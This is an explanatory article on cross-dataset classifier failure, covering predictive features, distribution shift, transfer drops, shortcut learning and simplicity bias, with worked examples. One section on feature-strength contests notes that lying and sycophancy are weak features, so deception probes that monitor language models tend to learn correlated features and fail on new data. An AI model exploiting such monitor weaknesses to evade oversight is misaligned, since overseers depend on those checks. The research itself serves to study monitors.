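# Why classifiers trained on one dataset fail on another: the role of differing predictive features

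## What does it mean for two datasets to have different predictive features?

Two datasets have different predictive features when properties of an input that correlate with its label in one dataset correlate with it less, or in the opposite direction, in the other. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and a learning algorithm fits it to labelled examples. Developers usually test a classifier on held-out examples from the same dataset, which measures its accuracy on similar data. It often scores far lower on a second dataset that has the same labels but comes from different cameras, writers or collectors. A common explanation for this drop is that the two datasets have different predictive features.

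Doctors look for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five standard image networks on ACRIMA, a set of 705 such photographs from Valencia. On held-out ACRIMA photographs, the networks ranked a random glaucomatous eye above a random healthy one 99.8% of the time. On RIM-ONE DL, a set of 485 photographs from three Spanish hospitals, they did so 66.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Both datasets use the same two labels, but ACRIMA's images are a saturated orange-red, while RIM-ONE DL's are darker, with a shadowed border. When the researchers matched every image's colour statistics to those of the training set, about a quarter of the average performance loss across their datasets disappeared. They did not identify the features behind the rest.

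In *Statistical Machine Learning for Medicinal Plant Leaves Classification* (2026), accuracy was 71% to 98% when the training and test leaves came from the same dataset, and 23% to 50% when they came from different datasets.

### Three kinds of shift

The dataset a classifier learns from is the source, and the different dataset that tests it is the target. Write p(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in the source, and q(x, y) for the same thing in the target. Any difference between p and q is a distribution shift. Three kinds have standard names:

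- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the label given the input does not, so p(x) ≠ q(x) while p(y | x) = q(y | x).
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: the proportions of the classes change, but each class looks as it did, so p(y) ≠ q(y) while p(x | y) = q(x | y).
- Concept shift: the same input now calls for a different label, or for the same label with a different probability, so p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x).

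Papers define "concept shift" differently. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the term only when the input distribution stays the same, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses it whether or not the inputs change as well. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) also points out that comparing p(y | x) with q(y | x) makes no sense at an x that occurs in only one of the datasets. Two hospitals with visibly different cameras, for example, may have almost no x in common.

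Terms such as covariate shift and concept shift are defined over the whole input, but a classifier may use only part of it. Tamang and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with dogs that sit in front of grass in the training photographs and wear a raincoat against a dark background in the test photographs. The relationship between the whole image and its label is the same in both sets. But suppose that grass appeared behind the dogs in training and never behind the cats. Then the probability of "dog" given grass may well have changed, and if it has, a classifier that uses only the background faces a concept shift. Predicting failure therefore requires examining individual features.

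### Useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a real number. A recorded column qualifies. So does the count of a word, the furriness of an animal in a photograph, or a direction in a neural network's activations. They wanted the definition in order to explain why tiny deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier, but nothing in it depends on that purpose. They code the two labels as +1 and −1, and they shift and scale each feature so that its mean over the dataset is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if

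E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

The left-hand side is the feature's usefulness, which is the average over the dataset of each example's label multiplied by its feature value. If high values go with +1 and low values with −1, most of the products are positive. If the feature is unrelated to the label, the positive and negative products cancel. When the dataset has equal numbers of positives and negatives, usefulness is the correlation between feature and label. When the numbers are unequal, its maximum is lower. In ORIGA, a third glaucoma dataset that Rahman and colleagues used, 26% of the photographs show the disease and the maximum is 0.88. In ACRIMA, 56% do and the maximum is 0.99. A fixed ρ is therefore a little harder to reach in ORIGA because its classes are less balanced.

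A feature f can have negative usefulness, in which case −f is the useful feature, as Ilyas and colleagues note. The absolute value of usefulness measures how strongly f correlates with the label, and the sign gives the direction of the correlation.

The predictive feature set of a dataset consists of the features whose usefulness, in absolute value, exceeds a chosen threshold. It is a property of the data, so one can compute it without training the classifier under study. Since any function counts as a feature, the complete set is infinite, and in practice researchers work from a list of candidates. The choice of candidates affects the result, because two columns that predict the label only in combination may each score zero while their product, also a feature, scores high. Two datasets for the same task can have different predictive feature sets. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026)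 cites a survey by Terčon and colleagues which found that the importance of linguistic features for telling machine-written text from human text varies with the text generator and the dataset.

The features a trained classifier relies on are those that change its output, so they are a property of the model rather than of the dataset. In the simple classifier that Ilyas and colleagues describe, the output is the sign of b + Σ w_f · f(x), a weighted sum of features plus a constant, and the classifier relies on the features whose weight w_f is not zero. For a deep network, they use the activations of the next-to-last layer as the features, because the final layer combines them in the same way. A classifier usually relies on only some of the predictive features in its training data. A difference between two datasets' predictive features therefore does not by itself determine how well a given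 classifier will perform, since the classifier is unaffected if a feature it never used stops being predictive.

### One feature, two datasets

We can compute a single feature's usefulness in the source and again in the target. Unless the feature is useless in both, there are four possibilities.

It may be useful in both with the same sign. A classifier that relies on it can then carry that part of its accuracy over, more of it or less according to how useful the feature still is. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured this directly in cell experiments. On day 2, features based on gene expression had a moderate negative correlation with the labels in both of the cell lines under study. (Negative in both counts as the same sign.)

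By day 7 those correlations had collapsed, so for any model trained on day 2, the features were useful only in the source data. Three kinds of model trained on day-2 data from one cell line all did badly on day-7 data from the same line. These models predicted a number rather than a class, but the mechanism is the same as in a classifier. The model keeps the weight it learned for a feature even when the feature is no longer predictive. If the feature still varies in the target data, it adds noise to the score, and if it has become constant, it adds the same amount to every score and doesn't help tell examples apart.

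In real datasets, a feature is often constant because its values are missing. *MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) combined four databases of mass shootings in the United States and trained models to predict an incident's severity from its circumstances. In the largest database, the Gun Violence Archive, five columns (the type of place, and the age, gender, race and mental health of the person involved) read "Unknown" for every incident. The best recall, the share of the gravest incidents that a model catches, was between 0.68 and 0.89 on the other three databases, while recall on the Archive averaged 0.20. The Archive figure is based on very few cases, since only 2 to 11 of its 6,162 incidents count as gravest, depending on the definition. A controlled test provides better evidence, because masking the same five columns in the other three databases reduced recall there to zero.

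Conversely, a classifier trained only on the Archive would learn nothing from the five columns that are constant there, so it would not use them in target databases where they are predictive. The columns would not make its predictions worse, but it would miss the accuracy that a classifier trained on the target would gain from them.

The worst case is a feature that is useful in both datasets but with opposite signs. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) constructs an example in which one feature appears in 10% of positive and 90% of negative training examples, but in 80% of positive and 20% of negative test examples. Its usefulness therefore goes from −0.8 to about +0.6. A classifier that relied on this feature alone would be right 90% of the time in training but only 20% of the time at test, which is much worse than guessing. A second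 feature in the same examples matches the label perfectly in both sets, so a classifier that relied only on that feature would lose no accuracy at test.

Reversals also occur without anyone planning them. One familiar detector of machine-written text scores a passage by the probability that a language model assigns to its words, assuming that machine text is more probable than human text. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) tested it on machine-written imitations of literary authors. For one author, the detector ranked the machine text above the human text in only about 5% of pairs, so reversing its scores would have made it an excellent detector. For another author, the figure was 53%, close to chance. This detector's rule was fixed in advance rather than learned from a source dataset, but a classifier that had learned the same rule from ordinary text would fail in the same way.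 The paper calls this kind of reversal the "feature-inversion trap".

### The transfer matrix and the two drops

A real classifier relies on many features at once, and its score on the target is the net result. To see the net result in every direction, researchers train on each dataset in turn, test on all of them, and set out the scores in a transfer matrix, with one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset. The glaucoma matrix of Rahman and colleagues, averaged over five networks and three repetitions, looks like this:

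| Trained on | Tested on ACRIMA | Tested on ORIGA | Tested on RIM-ONE DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.998 | 0.702 | 0.660 |
| ORIGA | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.758 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.635 | 0.716 | 0.932 |

The scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means the ranking is reversed. Because the AUROC compares positives with negatives and uses no cut-off, it does not depend on how common each class is, so pure label shift does not change it. It can also overstate how well a classifier makes actual decisions, which require a cut-off. With the cut-off chosen on ACRIMA, the ACRIMA-trained networks classified most RIM-ONE DL photographs as glaucoma and correctly identified only 10% to 25% of the healthy eyes, which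 could not be inferred from the AUROC of 0.660.

There are two ways to state the loss. The source-referenced drop is the classifier's score on its own dataset minus its score on the target. The target-referenced drop is the score of a classifier trained on the target minus the score of the source-trained classifier there. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, who call them the Source Drop and the Target Drop, point out that the first equals the second plus the difference between the two home scores. For the glaucoma datasets the two drops come out as follows:

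| Source → target | Source-referenced drop | Target-referenced drop |
|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA → ORIGA | 0.296 | 0.106 |
| ORIGA → ACRIMA | 0.066 | 0.256 |
| ACRIMA → RIM-ONE DL | 0.338 | 0.272 |
| RIM-ONE DL → ACRIMA | 0.297 | 0.363 |
| ORIGA → RIM-ONE DL | 0.050 | 0.174 |
| RIM-ONE DL → ORIGA | 0.216 | 0.092 |

Both columns average 0.211, as they must when every dataset serves as both source and target. But for each of the three pairs, the direction with the larger drop in performance in one column has the smaller drop in the other. The drop in going from ACRIMA to ORIGA is more than four times the drop in the reverse direction by one measure, and less than half of it by the other.

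Let AA and BB be the home scores of datasets A and B, let AB be the score of the A-trained classifier on B, and let BA be the reverse. The source-referenced drop from A to B exceeds the drop from B to A by (AA − BB) + (BA − AB). For the target-referenced drop, the difference is (BB − AA) + (BA − AB). The home scores have opposite signs in the two formulas, so the direction with the larger drop depends on the measure whenever the home scores differ by more than the cross scores do. For ACRIMA and ORIGA, the home scores differ by 0.190 and the cross scores by 0.040. For ACRIMA and RIM-ONE DL, the differences are 0.066 and 0.025, small enough that another set of training runs might change the result.

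When a classifier's same-dataset scores are close for two datasets, both reference points agree on which direction of transfer is worse. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained a logistic regression on stylistic measurements to separate human from machine answers in two collections, HC3 and ELI5. Trained and tested on the same collection, it scored 0.972 on HC3 and 0.945 on ELI5. It scored 0.673 when trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, and 0.735 in the other direction. The drop is larger from HC3 to ELI5 whether it is measured from the same-dataset score for the training collection or for the test collection.

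The two drops also depend on different features. A feature that is useful only in the source increases the source-referenced drop, because the source-trained classifier loses its benefit on the target. A feature that is useful only in the target doesn't affect the source-referenced drop but increases the target-referenced one, because only the target-trained classifier gains from it. The source-referenced drop also includes any difference in difficulty between the datasets. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. The task is harder where wheat grows more densely, so even a model trained on those fields would score lower.

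A fourth glaucoma dataset, G1020, is an extreme example of this. ACRIMA-trained networks averaged 0.483 on it, a source-referenced drop of 0.515. But the networks Rahman and colleagues trained on G1020 itself reached only 0.523, so the target-referenced drop is 0.040. Even the ratio of cup to disc in the optic nerve, one of the main things doctors check, scored only 0.526 there. Since none of the networks learned a good feature for G1020, relying on the wrong features can hardly have lowered the ACRIMA networks' score by much.

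Calderon and colleagues studied some 14,000 domain shifts in language tasks and concluded that a large source-referenced drop often reflects a move to a harder dataset. They recommend the target-referenced drop to anyone who can report only one figure. That drop is harder to measure because it requires enough labelled target data to train a second classifier. Koh and colleagues argue for the same comparison but could not make it in its pure form for any of their ten datasets. For several, they trained on a mixture of source and target data instead, which may understate what a classifier trained on the target alone would achieve.

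## Why does a classifier rely on some predictive features and ignore others?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of average error on examples from the source. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is −E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))]. Each feature lowers this loss by its weight times its usefulness in the source. The loss doesn't depend on the target, so if two features are equally useful in the source, it doesn't favour the one that is also useful in the target.

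Often several features predict the labels in the source dataset equally well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have separated the classes. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature. In such cases, which feature the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position,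 could not have taken this shortcut.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs can contain many predictive features besides the shapes, colours and backgrounds a person would name. They altered each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a trained network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it as that class. The alterations were too slight for a person to notice, so nearly every label in the resulting dataset looks wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, training on the altered pictures gave 87.9% and normal training gave 96.6%.

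In that version, the researchers chose each new label at random. In a second version they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. The visible features then predicted the training labels well but pointed to the wrong class at test. A network that relied on them alone would have got almost everything wrong, yet the networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The second version also helps answer the objection that the alterations may carry faint traces of visible features from the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed a small amount of test accuracy in the first version to these traces. Under the fixed rule, the visible features of the original picture point the network to the wrong class, so the traces are a poor explanation for its success.

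*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some images that fool a network exploit no predictive feature. This limits how much the theory explains about fooled networks, but it doesn't rule out predictive patterns that people can't see. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim that such patterns exist to medicine. Two datasets can therefore look alike to the people who collect them and still differ in what predicts the label. Such patterns could account for the part of the glaucoma networks' performance loss that colour matching did not remove.

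### Simplicity bias and shortcut learning

Real networks often ignore very useful features, although in the framework of Ilyas and colleagues a classifier uses any useful feature that lowers its loss. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four standard image networks on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car, and a 1 always came with a truck. All four networks separated the two classes perfectly using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the examples had no effect on the output, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicles, so such solutions exist, but ordinary training does not find them.

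This tendency is called simplicity bias, and it can reduce accuracy even on the source. In another of their datasets, Shah and colleagues combined one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy with several complicated ones that each allowed 100%. The networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the complicated ones and scored 100%.

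Researchers do not agree on what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the best decision boundary and how easily a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two broader terms. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. For a feature with two equally common values, usefulness is twice the predictivity minus one, so 90% predictivity is a usefulness of 0.8.

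Hermann and colleagues used artificial data to vary a feature's predictivity and scale separately. They fixed one feature's predictivity at 90% and made a second feature less predictive but larger. When the second feature was 85% predictive and 64 times as large, networks relied on it far more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more layers increased it. The team then drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square. A standard image network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when its colour was less predictive. This may be why networks so often classify by background, which usually fills more of a photograph than the object does.

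*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) summarises one line of theory that attributes the bias towards shortcut features to the usual training loss, which pushes a classifier towards the widest possible margin between its decision boundary and the examples. Margin maximisation cannot be the whole cause, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proves that shortcut features can dominate the boundary even when the margin is controlled.

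The amount of training data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A learner picks the rule with the smallest total cost

L + N · c

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and c is the average number of bits per example it takes to record the labels once the rule is known. Suppose that a rule based on colour costs 100 bits plus 0.6 per example, and a rule based on shape costs 1,000 bits plus 0.2 per example. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Colour is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and shape is cheaper beyond that. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with added colours and a strip of coded pixels at the edge. Across their settings, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of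 0.976 with the predicted ones.

More source data does not always help transfer, however. The coded strip predicted the labels very well, but only for a learner that had memorised many separate patterns, and the codes were specific to the training environments. The networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the strip when they had more. A simple shortcut can also raise the amount of data needed to learn a better feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a two-layer network can fail to learn a harder rule from an amount of data that would have been enough without the shortcut.

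Many of these experiments put features in conflict, which does not measure how much a classifier needs each one. For example, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", which Geirhos and colleagues describe as evidence that networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time. A standard network, ResNet50, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but only 28% when they scrambled local shape. Reliance also varied with the training data, with networks trained on medical images depending more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images depending more on texture.

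### The strength of a feature

Experiments from 2026 ran contests of this kind on a large scale with text. The researchers defined 37 features, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, and lying or truthful. For each pair of features, they built training data in which the two coincided. In one case, the first class was all Spanish code and the second was all English prose, so a classifier could succeed by learning to distinguish either Spanish from English or code from prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where relying on language would give the opposite answer to relying on code. They could build training data for 663 of the 666 possible pairs, and they trained on each pair in both arrangements (in this example, the other was English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

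Language models wrote the passages and checked their labels, and both classes drew on the same pool of topics. The researchers trained classifiers on top of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, mainly by fine-tuning it or by training a probe. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. A probe is a small linear classifier fitted to the model's internal activations, here averaged over the passage, while the model's weights stay unchanged.

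They measured each result as the classifier's average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on the test passages. They then gave each feature a strength score, chosen so that the difference between two features' scores matched the measured result as closely as possible, much as Elo ratings work in chess. To check the scores, they refitted them leaving out one pair at a time and predicted which feature in that pair would win. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

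Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies is therefore likely to learn almost anything else that coincides with lying in its training data, which is one reason to expect deception probes to perform poorly on new data. A model with 27 billion parameters learned all of the safety-relevant features more readily during fine-tuning, especially harmful advice, but they mostly stayed weak.

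For probes, the researchers can largely explain the ranking. Let **a** be the shift in the model's average activations when the first feature changes value, and **b** the shift for the second. In training the two features change together, so the classes differ by **a** + **b**, and a simple probe scores passages along that direction. A test passage that has the first feature but not the second lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is

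½(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²)

which is positive whenever the first feature moves the activations further. So the probe follows the feature with the larger effect on the activations, whether or not it is the one people care about. Fine-tuning fits this account less well. It responded to short planted strings, for example, much more than their effect on the average activations would suggest. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of only 0.63, so two classifiers trained on the same data by different methods may rely on different features and fail on different targets.

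In another experiment, the prompt named the wanted feature, for instance by telling the model to classify passages by how many figures they contain and ignore everything else. This moved fine-tuned classifiers towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, though some of the strongest features had less influence when named. Probes on the averaged activations barely moved, because the instruction changed the model's answers but hardly changed how it represented the passage. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, multiplied the odds in that feature's favour by about 40 on average for fine-tuning but only about 1.25 for probes, and it reversed only one of the 663 probe contests.

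The relative strength of two features does not always determine which one a classifier relies on. A model fine-tuned to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to use mood, but one fine-tuned to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned to use confidence. The researchers could not find out why. When two features were similarly strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

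These results deserve some caution. A person designed the experiments and wrote them up, but AI systems did most of the work of running them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author estimates around an 80% chance that the overall story is correct, but thinks that at least one conclusion is probably wrong. The biggest worry is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. The contests also use features that coincide perfectly in training, whereas features in most real datasets coincide only partly. With a third combination added to the training data and labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier handled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases.

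### Features that predict nothing

A network can also fail because of features that never predicted the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network whose inputs combine core and background features. Core features are correlated with the label in both the source and target datasets, while background features are unrelated to it in both. The datasets differ only in the background values, which are positive in the source and negative in the target.

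Each hidden unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive. Otherwise the unit outputs zero, and the example does not affect its weights. Because the starting weights are random, some units respond slightly more to one class. Training widens this difference until such a unit is active for almost all examples of that class and almost none of the other. Examples of the unit's own class increase its weights on every feature they contain, including the background, and examples of the other class decrease them. Suppose a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes. If the unit were active for every example, the contributions of +0.5 and −0.5 would cancel. If it is active for 98% of its own class and 2% of the other, the contributions are about +0.49 and −0.01, so its weight on the background grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens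 in their network but not in a linear one, where every unit is always active.

The extra weight does no harm in the source, but in the target the negative background values lower the unit's sum, often below zero, and the unit then stops responding to the core features. The network's loss is close to zero on the source and stays high on the target. Yet the background features have zero usefulness in both datasets, so the two predictive feature sets are identical, and comparing them would not reveal the failure.

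The evidence from larger networks is less direct. When Zhang and colleagues added red borders unrelated to the class to CIFAR-10 pictures, visualisations of what a deep network had learned clearly changed in colour. They also trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a pre-trained image model that performs well under distribution shift. The copies did about as well as CLIP on data like their training data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that misleading correlations in CLIP's representations should have hurt the copies and the original alike, so something else must explain the remaining gap. Contamination could explain it, but a copy that matches CLIP on the training images could differ from it on other images for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues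 conjecture that pre-training on diverse data helps because it leads a network to represent background features linearly, which keeps them from interfering with the core ones, and they offer preliminary evidence for this.

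## Why is the drop often larger in one direction?

Accuracy can drop far more when a classifier is trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B than when the two are swapped. A small worked example shows how this happens even when both classifiers make the best possible use of their training data, so that neither simplicity bias nor a shortage of examples contributes to the difference.

### Colour and shape

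Suppose objects are red or blue and round or square, and half are labelled +1 and half −1. Red and round indicate +1, while blue and square indicate −1. Within each class, colour and shape vary independently. In dataset A, colour matches the label 95% of the time and shape matches it 80% of the time. In dataset B, colour matches the label 50% of the time and shape again matches it 80% of the time. Colour therefore has a usefulness of 0.9 in A and 0 in B, and shape has a usefulness of 0.6 in both.

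The best way to combine independent clues of this kind is a weighted vote, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, crediting the result to Nitzan and Paroush. Each clue has the weight

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the clue agrees with the label. A clue that is right 95% of the time changes the odds of +1 by a factor of 19, up or down. Independent clues multiply the odds, so their logarithms add.

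In A, the weight of colour is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the weight of shape is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. Whenever the two conflict, colour wins, so the A-trained classifier's decisions follow colour alone. This is the right policy for A. Colour and shape conflict in 23% of its objects, and colour is right in 19 of every 23 such cases. In B, the weight of colour is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the B-trained classifier follows shape. The transfer matrix is:

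| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 80% |

The A-trained classifier does no better than guessing on B, although B contains a feature that was equally useful in A. The B-trained classifier is as accurate on A as on B, but it would be more accurate on A if it also used colour.

If colour instead agrees with the label only 30% of the time in B, its usefulness there is −0.4. The A-trained classifier still follows colour, so it is right only 30% of the time on B, well below chance. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) treats a near-zero score on a test where the shortcut contradicts the label as a sign that the model relies on the shortcut. The B-trained classifier gives colour a weight of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, which is still too small in magnitude to overrule shape, so it continues to score 80% on both datasets.

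If the reversal is strong enough, the asymmetry mostly disappears. Once colour agrees with the label less than 20% of the time in B, "blue means +1" is a better rule there than "round means +1", and the B-trained classifier adopts it. Both classifiers then fail badly on the other dataset. The drops, in percentage points, are:

| Colour agreement in B | Source → target | Accuracy on target | Source-referenced drop | Target-referenced drop |
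|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A → B | 50% | 45 | 30 |
| 50% | B → A | 80% | 0 | 15 |
| 30% | A → B | 30% | 65 | 50 |
| 30% | B → A | 80% | 0 | 15 |
| 10% | A → B | 10% | 85 | 80 |
| 10% | B → A | 5% | 85 | 90 |

The direction that looks worse can depend on the metric as well as on the reference point. AUROC uses the whole score, not only its sign. With colour at 50% in B, the A-trained classifier has 50% accuracy on B but an AUROC of 0.65, because it still ranks round objects above square ones of the same colour. Its AUROC on A is 0.98, and the B-trained classifier's AUROC is 0.80 on both datasets. The source-referenced drop is still larger from A to B (0.33 against 0), but the target-referenced drop is now slightly larger from B to A (0.18 against 0.15).

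The weighted vote assumes that the learner knows each clue's reliability. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, proves that an ordinary learning method, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, behaves the same way on the same kind of two-feature data. Given unlimited data, it follows the changeable feature (colour, here) whenever that feature is more useful in the source than the stable one (shape). The source-referenced drop is then half the difference between colour's usefulness in the source and in the target, which is (0.9 − 0)/2 = 0.45. The target-referenced drop, measured against the rule that follows shape, is (0.6 − 0)/2 = 0.30.

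According to Li's formula, a learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer training errors has about a 99% chance of picking colour after 400 examples from A, so this preference does not require unlimited data.

### Three sources of asymmetry

In the example, A's predictive features include all of B's. A classifier trained on B therefore uses only features that also work in A, whereas one trained on A may use features that don't work in B. The drop can be larger in one direction even when no single feature dominates. Suppose that in A, colour, size and shape each agree with the label 80% of the time, while in B only shape does, and colour and size are random. The classifier trained on A takes a majority vote of the three features. It scores 90% on A but 65% on B, because colour and size outvote shape for a quarter of B's objects. The classifier trained on B scores 80% on both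 datasets.

However, containment alone does not guarantee a loss. If colour agreed with the label only 70% of the time in A, the classifier trained on A would follow shape whenever shape and colour disagreed, so the two classifiers would make identical decisions.

A strong feature in one dataset can also mask a weaker one that both datasets share. In the original example, shape is exactly as useful in A as in B, but colour is so reliable in A that shape never changes a decision. Masking weakens when there are more shared features. Suppose that size and texture, like shape, agreed with the label 80% of the time in both datasets. The three weights total 4.16, so when all three features agree, they can outweigh colour's 2.94. The A-trained classifier would then score 75% on B, while a classifier trained on B would score 90%.

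Relying on the feature that is stronger in the source can hurt or help, depending on the target. In one of Li's simulations, the changeable feature has a usefulness of 0.80 in the source and the stable one has 0.55, so the learner follows the changeable one. This gives 35% accuracy if that feature's usefulness falls to −0.30 in the target, but 85% if it falls only to 0.70, which is better than the 77.5% that the stable feature would give. The training data and the learned rule are the same in both cases, so the source data could not have shown which outcome to expect.

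Li also proves that masking cannot cause errors in this model if the stable feature matches the label perfectly. The regression still gives colour some weight, but never enough to outweigh shape. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because simplicity bias can lead them to ignore a feature that matches the label perfectly. In a network, the masking feature may therefore be whichever is easier to extract.

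The last cause of asymmetry is a feature that never varies in the source dataset, like the constant columns in the Gun Violence Archive. Suppose that every object in B is red. A classifier trained on B then has 80% accuracy on A, compared with 95% for one trained on A. The A-trained classifier adds 2.94 to the score of every object in B and labels them all +1, so its accuracy there is 50%. But it still ranks round objects above square ones, so its AUROC on B is 0.80, the same as that of a classifier trained on B, and moving the cut-off would restore its accuracy to 80%. A feature can therefore do more lasting harm when it is constant in the source than when it is constant in the target.

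A classifier trained on data where a feature is constant also has no evidence that it should ignore the feature. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a square whose points are labelled by whether they lie in the left or the right half. One dataset covers the whole square, and the other covers only a horizontal line through the middle. A straight boundary learned from the whole square also works on the line. But a classifier trained only on the line could learn any of the many boundaries that separate its points perfectly, including nearly horizontal ones that mislabel almost half of the square. Two such boundaries can disagree about nearly every point in the square.

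Zhang and colleagues call transfer from the line to the square almost impossible, which is a worst-case judgement. Logistic regression trained on the line, with a penalty on the feature weights, would give height no weight and so find the correct vertical boundary. But it would learn the same boundary if the true one were tilted, and would then misclassify part of the square.

### A bound that is nearly symmetric

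Much of the theory of cross-dataset error starts from a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Fix a class H of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, every classifier h in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where err_S and err_T are error rates on the source and the target. The term λ is the lowest total, source error plus target error, that any single classifier in H can reach. It is large when no one rule works well on both datasets. The divergence d compares how often pairs of classifiers disagree:

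d(S, T) = 2 · max |Pr_S(h ≠ h′) − Pr_T(h ≠ h′)|

with the maximum taken over all pairs h and h′ in H. (Strictly, it is a supremum, since there may be no largest value.) The divergence depends only on the inputs, so researchers can estimate it without any labels from the target.

d is the same from A to B as from B to A because it uses an absolute value, and λ is the same because it is a sum. Swapping source and target therefore changes only the source error in the bound. The bound is always lower in the direction with the lower source error, whatever the features are.

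In the colour and shape example, this gives the wrong order. Let H contain the linear rules with no constant term, which here amount to following colour, following shape, or doing the opposite of either. Colour and shape point different ways in 23% of A's objects and 50% of B's, so ½ d is 0.27. The best joint rule is to follow shape, which is wrong 20% of the time in each dataset, so λ is 0.40. The bounds are then:

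| Source → target | Source error | ½ d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| B → A | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

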